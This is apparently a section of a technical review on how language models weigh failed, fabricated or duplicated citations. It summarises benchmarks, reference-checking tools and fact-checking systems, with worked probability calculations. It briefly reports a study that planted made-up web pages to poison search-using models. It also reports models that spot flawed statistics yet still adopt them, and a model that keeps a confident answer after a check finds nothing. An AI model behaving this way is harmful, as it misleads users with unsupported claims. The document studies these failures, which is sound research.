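Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, but increased them by up to 4.6 points for Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models. DeepSeek's errors hardly changed. Mao and colleagues had found large increases in errors for every model they tested, but they used different models, phrasings and judges.

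Five of the seven models that Khurana and colleagues tested did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. They report this for all seven, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek did worse on false claims with no citation. Their general finding, that citations disturb judgements of true claims, doesn't depend on this result holding for every model.

An invented article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The phrasing of the citation mattered more, and results varied by 4 to 17 points across phrasings within a model. "According to" followed by the source was usually among the riskiest forms, and an author and year alone was the safest for six models. A benchmark that uses only one phrasing could therefore misrepresent how a model treats citations.

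### What AuthorityBench can't show

The "real" citations refer to real publications, but many of them probably don't support the claims. Wikipedia's general-knowledge statements came without academic references, so the team filled in authors, journals and years from the other three domains. The science claims come from exam questions, and their citations come from a separate collection of research papers. By design, half of all pairings combine a claim from one domain with a citation from another. A model that objects to a medical journal as the source for a fact about a pop group is right to question the citation, even if it is wrong to reject the fact.

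The models also had little information to work with. A surname, a journal and a year are rarely enough to establish whether an article exists, particularly without a title. Similar reactions to real and fabricated citations are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the difference, since it may have had no way to detect it.

The judge is another source of doubt. It is a small model that couldn't look up sources, and it gave each answer a single label. Khurana and colleagues don't specify how it should label an answer that accepts the claim but doubts the citation, which is often the best answer. Two researchers labelled 1,500 of the outputs and agreed on 90.7% of them, but that figure appears to measure their agreement with each other, not with the judge.

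Half the claims in this benchmark are true whichever citation they have, so a fabricated citation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the best strategy is to ignore it. In most real documents, however, a fabricated citation is evidence against the claim, as it was in the wells example. A model that has learned this would reject more true claims here and lose marks for it. The balanced design can show whether citations affect a model, but not how large the effect should be.

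### Worse judgement or more rejection?

A change in error rates can have more than one explanation. When claims had fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32.1% to 47.1% on true claims and fell from 17.0% to about 10.5% on false ones. The model may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or more likely to reject claims of both kinds.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, treats a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from its overall readiness to accept claims. It assumes that each claim gets an internal score for how true it seems. The scores of true claims form one bell curve and those of false claims form another of the same width. The model accepts every claim whose score is above some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′*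 ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. A value of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Raising the cut-off makes the model reject more claims of both kinds but leaves d′ unchanged.

The calculation needs the share of true claims the model accepts, H, and the share of false claims it accepts, F:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The position of the cut-off, c, comes from the same two numbers:

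> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the model leans towards rejection. If an error means a wrong verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 100 − 32.1 = 67.9% of the true claims when there was no citation, and the rest follows:

| | No citation | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 67.9% | 52.9% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| z(H) | 0.464 | 0.073 |
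| z(F) | −0.954 | −1.255 |
| d′ | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.59 |

Adding a fabricated citation reduced the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about 6%, but raised its threshold for accepting a claim substantially. In an equal mix of true and false claims, the model would accept 42% of claims without a citation and 32% with a fabricated one. The fabricated citations mostly made it more likely to reject claims, which is close to blanket scepticism about cited claims.

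The calculation assumes that errors on true claims are wrong verdicts. This fits Khurana and colleagues' description of those errors as denials of correct facts. However, the judge's label was "hallucinated", which could also cover an answer that accepted a true claim and then invented details about the cited article. The calculation would not apply to such answers.

The 6.5-point fall can also be read as a drop from the model's overall error rate of 24.7%, because the paper measures some changes from the overall rate and others from the rate for that kind of claim. On this second reading, the model would accept 18.1% of false claims with fabricated citations, and d′ would drop to 0.98, a serious loss of discrimination. The first reading is more likely, because the second would mean that Gemma 3 4B makes slightly fewer errors with fabricated citations than with none, while Khurana and colleagues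 report more errors in every model.

Other models may have had a larger fall in d′. For Llama 3.1 8B, d′ fell from roughly 1.07 to 0.80, though this estimate has to combine figures from the full set and the sample. Llama also went from leaning towards acceptance to leaning towards rejection.

### Flaws that models can find but don't always act on

AuthorityBench's prompts contained almost nothing to show that a citation was bad. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models sources with a visible flaw. These sources were messages from colleagues rather than published documents, but they pose a similar problem for the model to a cited report with flawed figures.

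Each prompt is a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and the language model has to give its own estimate. In the venture capital scenario, the number is the share of a company's customers who stay with it. A senior partner offers a hunch, a colleague passes on a bank's figure, an executive at another company gives a third, and an analyst reports the result of a model. Pradhan and Goley varied only how the analyst's message presented the result. It could be a bare number, or it could come with a sensible method, with or without supporting statistics, or with technical jargon that didn't suit the task. In the most important version, the method was sensible but the statistics were impossible.

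For example, the analyst uses data from 2,400 accounts to report that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about 8 million accounts.

The other two subjects had subtler flaws. In marketing, the analyst compared 14 regions, seven with an advertising campaign and seven without. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions in half, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or 0.00029. The p-value in the message is 0.00003. In public health, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate at more than about 0.75.

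The six models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4. When given only the analyst's message and an instruction to review it for statistical problems, they identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five of them identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. Rates for the marketing flaw ranged from 0% to 23%. The models also criticised every valid message, so counting only whether a reviewer raised concerns would not have distinguished good statistics from bad.

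To measure the analyst's influence on the final estimate, Pradhan and Goley used an index:

> influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst reports 49% and the others average 82%. If the model's final estimate is 55%, the analyst's influence is (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.82. A value of 0 means the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

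When nobody agreed with the analyst, a sensible method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase, although a model that recognised them as impossible should have treated them no better than missing statistics. Unsuitable jargon had little effect. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was the most credible, models chose the analyst with impossible statistics between 76% and 100% of the time, so the narrow interval did more than pull their estimates towards a precise number.

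In their written reasoning, five models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of the venture-capital chats, far less often than in the reviews. Even after questioning it, Haiku 4.5 endorsed the analyst 77% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 48% of the time. Opus 4.5 called one interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it. These rates are approximate because another model classified the doubts, and it agreed only moderately with a human reader on which passages counted.

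Support for the finding varies across the three subjects. In marketing, the models mostly couldn't find the flaw even in a review, so their trust in the analyst doesn't show that they failed to use an ability they had. In venture capital, where the flaw was easiest to find, some models discounted the flawed statistics. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of all the sources' influence across every pattern of agreement. For Opus 4.5, that share was 72% when the statistics were valid and 60% when they were impossible or missing. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave the analyst about the same weight whether the statistics were impossible or missing, as a careful reader would.

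Public health has the clearest evidence that the model can detect an error but not use that ability in chats. Opus 4.5 found the impossible correlation of 0.97 in 96% of reviews, but in the chats the analyst's share of influence rose from 75% to 84% when the impossible correlation replaced the valid one of 0.71. The higher correlation looks stronger unless the reader checks whether it is possible.

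The reviews and the chats differ in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. The model has to write a statistical review in one and give an estimate in the other, so some of the gap could come from the instructions.

### Telling the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tested that possibility by adding instructions to the chats. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. The second instruction was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the kinds of check that would expose the flaws, such as comparing the width of a confidence interval with the sample size. Writing such a list requires knowing the flaws in advance, so the third instruction tests the most that a prompt might achieve.

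They conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because models that reduced their trust in impossible statistics also reduced it in valid ones. This table gives the analyst's influence before and after the checklist, calculated from their results:

| Model | Impossible: before | Impossible: after | Valid: before | Valid: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
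| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The checklist greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's trust in sound evidence, but "blanket scepticism" is too strong a description of its overall effect. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. It grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, whose trust in valid statistics fell by only 0.04. The phrase fits the second instruction better, at least for Sonnet 4.5, whose influence scores dropped by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones.

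The checklist made Qwen and OLMo rely more on the analyst, even when the analyst's statistics were impossible. Perhaps its statistical checks drew attention to the only source that gave statistics. Telling a model to look for bad evidence can have side effects that differ between models.

### What the models represent internally

A model might ignore a flaw because it doesn't detect it, or because it detects it but doesn't use that information. To try to tell these cases apart, Pradhan and Goley trained *probes* for Qwen and OLMo. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. A probe that still works on the new subject has learned something general, but one that fails may have learned only to recognize a particular interval.

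A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. The second kind of probe had scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read only the analyst's message, though the researchers had to reverse its answers for some pairs of subjects.

In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the venture-capital chats detected the impossible interval almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995, so the model still contained the information in a form specific to that subject. Pradhan and Goley describe the signal about the statistics as suppressed to chance, but the signal they failed to find was a general one that the numbers were wrong, which could help a model with an unfamiliar flaw.

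Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In another experiment on Qwen, the researchers scrambled the model's internal record of the analyst's wording and then restored it one layer at a time. The wording strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone, but hardly affected it when others agreed. Valid and impossible statistics gave nearly identical results. The researchers made Qwen answer without writing out its reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't show what happens during long reasoning.

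### Effects of later training

OLMo's developers release versions from successive stages of *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, so Pradhan and Goley could follow the problem through them. The scores are differences in the analyst's influence:

| Stage | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.44 | 0.02 |
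| Training on preferred responses | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Training made the model much better at distinguishing suitable methods from jargon, apart from a dip at the second stage, but barely improved its response to impossible numbers. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics problems, and Pradhan and Goley point out that such tasks teach a model to reason from the numbers it receives without questioning them. They also suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so pretraining contains few examples of inconsistent ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model before fine-tuning, and they studied these stages in only one family of models.

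### Choosing between good and bad websites

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied whether models judge a source partly by where it appeared, as readers usually do. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. They gave each document a web address and warned models in the prompts to disregard untrustworthy sources. Because the subjects were fictional, models couldn't answer from memory.

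In the first task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the correct response was "I don't know". OpenAI's o3 repeated the figure from a fan-fiction story 99.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but repeated it 71% of the time. In the second task, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When *Britannica* contradicted fan fiction, o3 was wrong only 2.8% of the time. In the third task, models summarised a subject using a reliable and an unreliable document that contained different facts, and o3 included material from the fan fiction in about half its summaries.

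All the models could say which sources were better when asked, so the fan fiction results, like those for the impossible statistics, show a gap between what a model can recognise and what it writes. The contrast between the first two tasks is especially relevant to failed citations, because the models could reject a bad source when a better one was available, but a claim with a dead link or a fabricated reference often has no better source nearby. The first task is strict, because it counts any answer except "I don't know" as an error, even one that gives the figure and warns that it comes from a story. The rates may have improved since, as these models are now well over a year old and Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models that reason before answering generally did better.

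In an earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on controversial questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored whether it contained scientific references or had a neutral tone. The models in Pradhan and Goley's study responded strongly to a description of a method, so newer models may be more sensitive to the look of good evidence. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used very different materials.

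In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted pages with made-up claims on topics that had little or no reliable coverage online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro added a caveat in 40 of the 149 answers (27%) that used or cited these pages. The rate was 16% when the user asked neutrally and 41% when the user sounded sceptical. The study had no well-supported pages for comparison, so it can't show whether sceptical questions make models more discerning or just make them add more caveats to everything.

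### What a sound test needs

A better test would keep AuthorityBench's paired claims but have the model give a probability instead of a verdict. The change in the model's odds would then show the likelihood ratio it applied. If the model lowers the probability of the wells claim from 0.70 to 0.28 after finding that the cited article doesn't exist, it has applied a ratio of 1/6. If it also lowers the probability to 0.28 after finding a dead link, it is treating a dead link and a nonexistent article as equally strong evidence against the claim, even though they are very different failures.

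The prompts would have to contain evidence of each failure, such as an error page, an unsuccessful catalogue search or the text of the nitrate survey. They should also include citations that support the claim. Without these, as in the study by Guerra and colleagues, nobody can distinguish sensible caution from blanket scepticism.

True claims with bad citations are just as necessary. In the wells example, 280 of the 535 claims with failed citations were true. The researchers would need two mixtures of claims. The first has equal numbers of true and false claims for every kind of citation, which shows whether the citation changes the answer. The second pairs fabricated citations with false claims more often than with true ones, which shows whether the change is the right size. A model can be calibrated only to rates it has some reason to expect, so the second mixture should come from real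 documents that someone has checked, or the prompt should give the rates.

Discrimination and calibration need separate scores, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Imagine three models that judge the 1,000 invented claims from the wells example, of which 70% are true. The first gives the ideal probability for each kind of citation. The second gives every claim 0.70. The third is sceptical of everything and divides the ideal odds by six. Here discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

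| Model | Source supports | Dead link | Non-supporting | Fabricated | Discrimination | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Same for all | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sceptical of all | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The second model is calibrated, since 70% of the claims it assigns a probability of 0.70 are true, but it has learned nothing about citations. The third ranks the claims correctly, so its discrimination score is the best possible given the available evidence, but it badly underestimates how many are true. Measuring only calibration or only discrimination would therefore give one of these models a top score.

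Scoring should also grade the claim and the citation separately. An answer that withdraws a fabricated reference but still considers the claim likely may be right on both, and a single label such as "hallucinated" can't show this. The tests should also include ordinary tasks, such as summarizing several sources, because a model that can find a flaw when asked to review a source may still rely on that source when writing.

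Finally, researchers should test models on some kinds of failure that were left out of the training data. A developer might train a model on dead links and fabricated articles, then test it on retracted papers and pages whose content has changed. The test should also include new subjects and citation formats, because phrasing changed AuthorityBench's results so much and the probes for impossible statistics transferred poorly between subjects. If a model does well only on the failures it trained on, it may have learned to recognise those examples without learning how to weigh a claim with a bad citation.

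## Looking for the source, or for other evidence

A model with a search tool can often find out why [7] failed, or find evidence about the wells that doesn't depend on [7] at all. It should try the cheap checks before the expensive ones:

1. Open the address.
2. Look for a copy in a web archive.
3. Search catalogues for the work by identifier, title and author.
4. Search for evidence on the claim itself.
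5. Report what the searches found and what they didn't.

If any of these checks finds the source, the model can go straight to reading it. If a check finds nothing, the model can infer less from that result when the archive or catalogue is less complete.

### Opening the address and trying the archives

Rao and colleagues built the first two checks into *urlhealth*, the tool they released with their April 2026 audit. It is 83 lines of code, and a model can call it while writing. It returns one of four verdicts:

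| Verdict | What the tool observed | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The server reported success | An error message on a working page, changed content, or a new owner of the site |
| Dead | A 404, with an archived copy | An archived copy of an error page |
| Likely hallucinated | A 404, with no archived copy | A real page that nobody archived, or a mistyped address |
| Unknown | Any other response, or none | A paywall, a bot check, a temporary fault or a dead site |

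An archived copy is the most useful result, because the model can read the page as it was around the time the author cited it. The lack of an archived copy is weak evidence against the claim, and in the earlier example it lowered confidence in the wells claim only from 0.56 to 0.49. Before giving up, the model can search the county's new website for the report's title, since the county may have moved the file rather than deleted it.

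Rao and colleagues tested the tool by giving three models 435 questions written by experts and letting them check and replace their own links. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the tool while writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it afterwards in a separate turn.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with it | "Unknown" links with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
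| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a large improvement, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out the "unknown" links. When the researchers opened 600 such links from the same models' earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. At each model's own rate, dead links would add 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the final rates. The paper also reports that 1.8% of the links GPT-5.1 proposed were likely hallucinated, three times its final rate of broken links. The model may have later dropped some of these.

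A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

The experiment tested whether links worked but not whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model could score well by swapping a dead link to the county's arsenic report for a working link to the nitrate survey, which would leave the reader worse off.

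### Searching catalogues

Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. A sensible manual search starts with any link, identifier, page numbers or venue in the reference, then moves to a web search for the title. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, used this order.

A model should keep searching for a source when the DOI fails. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 939 references from AI survey papers that an automated search had failed to match. Of these, 154 had a DOI that returned a 404, but in at least 33 cases the DOI had apparently lost its ending when a program extracted the text from a PDF. Another 737 partly matched a catalogue entry, and İlter attributes those failures to text extraction as well. Only 48, or 5.1%, resembled nothing in the catalogues. İlter inferred these causes from similarity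 scores, so they are rough, but they suggest that a model should check its own copy of a reference for errors before blaming the author.

Automated reference checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 71 of them sound and 33 bad. The last column divides the share of bad references that each tool flagged by the share of sound ones:

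| Tool | Bad references flagged | Sound references flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 1.0 |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 1.9 |

On this test, a flag from HalRef was uninformative, and a flag from any of the others roughly doubled the odds that a reference was bad. If 4 references in 1,000 are fabricated, about the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, a flagged reference would still have only about an 8 in 1,000 chance of being fabricated. A pass is more informative. Of the 36 references that RefChecker accepted, 35 were sound. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. "Bad" also included real works cited with the wrong authors or journal.

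Of two published rules for deciding that a cited work doesn't exist, the stricter one suits a model better, because telling a user that an author invented a source is a serious accusation. The looser rule, from *HalluCitation Matters*, counts a reference as non-existent if no matching paper turns up, or if the nearest one differs in at least two important details that no reliable source confirms. That rule could wrongly count a badly garbled reference to a real paper as non-existent. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, reviewers applied the stricter rule, which required both that repeated manual searches fail and that the reference contain verifiably false details.

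Complete lists help to meet that standard. If a reference gives a journal, volume and page, and the issue's table of contents lists a different article on that page, the reference is wrong, whatever the catalogues contain. But scholarly catalogues leave out many local government documents, so failing to find the county's survey report there is hardly evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Searching for the claim itself

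If the source doesn't turn up, the model can look for other evidence on arsenic in the wells. Searching for relevant documents and then judging a claim is called *retrieval-augmented verification*. Researchers first studied it with fixed collections of documents. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, has claims to check against Wikipedia. SciFact, from 2020, has 1,409 scientific claims to check against 5,183 research abstracts. Both allow the answer that there isn't enough information.

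That answer depends on the collection. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenFC* that a SciFact claim with no evidence in those abstracts may have plenty on the open web. They left such claims out when they tested systems that search the web.

SAFE, a 2024 system, moved the search to Google. It splits an answer into individual facts, searches for each one, and judges whether the snippets on the results page support it. FIRE, from 2025, decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again.

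*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested these systems on 621 claims from research reports that AI agents had written. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was right 55.9% of the time and FIRE 58.5%. The published scores imply that about 62% of the claims were supported, so calling every claim supported would have been more accurate than either system. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that snippet-based checkers often answer "unsupported" when a search fails.

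Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, because the experts who set the correct answers revised them after reading its verdicts. But the experts' accuracy on a hidden set of claims with known answers rose from 60.8% when they worked alone to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the systems' verdicts.

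*DeepFact* combines contradicted and inconclusive claims in its scoring, but the difference between them matters when a citation fails. *OpenFC* (September 2026) separates them. Its four verdicts are supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information, and Wang and colleagues specify that "not enough information" doesn't imply the claim is false. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide when to search, which pages to open and when to stop. It averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with web search and 56.3% without it.

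Most of OpenFC's lead comes from the three benchmarks whose training examples it had learned from. On the other three, it averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 with search averaged 56.1%. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53% to 77% on claims from professional fact-checkers, but it made no difference on SciFact and lowered accuracy from 61% to 56% on health claims. More recent models may do better, but searching first evidently doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

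### When several pages repeat one source

A search for the 31% figure might find three websites that give the same number. They are stronger evidence if they report separate surveys than if they all copied one press release.

In the earlier example, one independent survey raised the probability of the wells claim to 0.80 despite a fabricated citation. Two more independent surveys of the same strength would raise it to 0.997. Three copies of one survey should leave it at 0.80, but a model that counts the copies as separate surveys will wrongly raise it to 0.997.

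In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample included only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many near-copies.

They also tested whether copies persuade models. They invented people, made up false claims about them, and showed each claim to four models in one or more news reports. This table shows how often the models accepted the false claims:

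| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it seems to have been counting outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only one report. None of the models had any way to tell whether a claim was true, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

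Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but discounted the copies too much. Three copies of one report should count as one report, and it accepted a single report 64% of the time. With the note, it never accepted the three copies and usually answered "false". When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it did so every time, so the forced choice explains part of the result. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also reports that an instruction about shared sources can weaken evidence that isn't a copy. The effect it cites from earlier work is small, at most 0.12 on a log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points for a claim near 50%.

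Removing the copies before the model reads them works better than a warning. In a simulation with real articles and inserted false claims, Metales and colleagues used two detectors to find groups of copies and showed the model one report from each group. Phi4 then accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of copied false claims fell similarly, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

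Rewording makes copies much harder to find. The detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten. The second detector, which checked whether a later report added new names, caught most of the rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. A model checking the wells claim should therefore look for evidence of separate work, such as a different laboratory, sampling date or number of wells.

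An error can also end up being supported by a copy of itself, which is called *circular citation*. An encyclopedia article might state the 31% figure without a source, a newspaper might copy it, and an editor might then cite the newspaper in the encyclopedia. The two pages would then appear to confirm each other. The model can look for the earliest version of the claim and check what evidence its author had. If the earliest version is the encyclopedia's unsourced sentence, the newspaper article provides no further evidence for the figure.

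Fabricated references can gain false support in the same way. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Later authors can copy these references, which is how non-existent works end up on Google Scholar. To confirm that a work exists, the model needs a publisher's page, a library record or the text itself, not just a catalogue entry built only from other papers' reference lists.

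A link with an *expired domain* can still work but lead to the wrong page. If the organisation that published the survey stops paying for its web address, someone else can buy it and put up new pages, perhaps an advertisement for water filters that mentions arsenic. A tool that checks only status codes will report the link as live. The model can check whether the publisher has changed by comparing the page with an archived copy from around the citation's date. A new owner's page isn't evidence about the original survey or the author who cited it.

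*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error from an outside source more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. A model that partly recalls the 31% figure from its training data may therefore accept the figure too readily when a page repeats it.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

Archive requests cost almost nothing, but reading documents to check every claim in a long report would be slow and expensive. A lookup is more worthwhile when it is more likely to change what the model does.

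Suppose a model earns 1 point for accepting a true claim, loses 1 for accepting a false one, and earns 0 for abstaining. In the invented wells example, 375 of the 1,000 claims have a dead or fabricated address, and 56% of those claims are true. Without a lookup, the model does best by accepting them all, which earns an average of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 points per claim.

Now suppose that an archive search separates the two kinds perfectly. Two-thirds of the addresses are dead, and accepting those claims earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 each. The other third are fabricated, and accepting those claims would earn 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 each, so the model abstains and earns 0. The average is ⅔ × 0.40, or about 0.27. The search is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for searching is less than about 0.15 points.

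Real archives have gaps, so this table shows the benefit of reading archived copies both when the archive is complete and when it has copies of only half the dead pages. The recovered pages are assumed to support six-sevenths of the true claims and a third of the false ones, the same proportions as for the real sources that still open in the example.

| Lookup | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
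| Half-complete archive, without reading the copies | 0.13 |
| Half-complete archive, reading the copies | 0.17 |
| Complete archive, without reading the copies | 0.27 |
| Complete archive, reading the copies | 0.33 |

With a half-complete archive, most of the benefit comes from reading the page, and just learning that it once existed adds about 0.01 points.

In a genre where 95% of cited claims are true, a claim with a fabricated citation still has a 0.76 probability of being true. The model would accept the claim whatever the archive search showed, so the search has no value for that decision, though the user may still want to know about the citation. If the penalty for accepting a false claim rises to 3 points, the model should abstain whether the dead address is unexplained or the link is confirmed dead. Only reading the source or finding other evidence could then justify accepting the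 claim.

### Models that answer without looking

A model may skip a check even when it is free and certain to work. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one candidate met a rule. In one example, Lucas met all three conditions, while Emma met two and her third was marked "NOT_SUPPLIED". The instructions said that this meant unknown, not false, and allowed one tool call that would supply the missing value.

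Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer without the missing value in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). In Emma's case, it wrote in its reasoning that her missing value could change the answer, then excluded her because it couldn't confirm that she qualified. Gemma 4 31B called the tool all 512 times. The models had different prompt formats, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma is generally more careful.

Bronder then replayed the 33 failures from the point where Qwen had answered, with three different tool results. When the tool returned the missing value, Qwen withdrew its answer all 33 times if the value contradicted it and kept the answer all 33 times if the value supported it. When the tool returned no value, Qwen also kept its firm answer all 33 times, although it still had no basis for that answer.

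The last result is worrying when a citation fails, because many archive and catalogue searches return nothing. A model that behaves like Qwen would search for the survey, find nothing, and keep stating the 31% figure just as confidently.

Bronder also tested an automatic repair, in which another program tried every permitted value in the missing field. If the correct answer depended on the value and the model had given a firm answer, the program made the tool call and asked the model to answer again. In a separate set of 64 cases, the program intervened 21 times. The model's first answer was wrong in 10 of those cases and right by luck in 11. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones, which raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64.

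The rule can be applied without knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive for citations. A similar program could detect when an answer relies on [7] but the model never opened that source. But a web search has no short list of possible results, and it often fails to settle the question. Bronder's tasks were also artificial, and the experiment didn't measure how often the program would trigger unnecessary checks in ordinary use.

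### Reporting the search

After a failed search, the model should say where it looked, so that someone else can look elsewhere. For the wells, it might write, "The county's link returns an error. I found no copy in the Wayback Machine and no report with this title on the county's current website. The report may have been removed, or it may never have existed." If the model finds a different survey, it should cite that survey as new evidence and not list it under [7] as though the author had used it.

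| What the search found | What the model can report |
|---|---|
| An archived copy | The date of the copy and what it contains |
| A reliable catalogue record but no text | The source exists, but the model couldn't read it |
| No copy and no record | The places it searched, and that the source may be missing or fabricated |
| Several pages that repeat one report | One source, with a link to the earliest version |
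| An independent source | What that source found, as separate evidence |
| No evidence for or against the claim | The claim is unconfirmed, which doesn't mean it is false |

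## Testing whether a source that opens supports the claim

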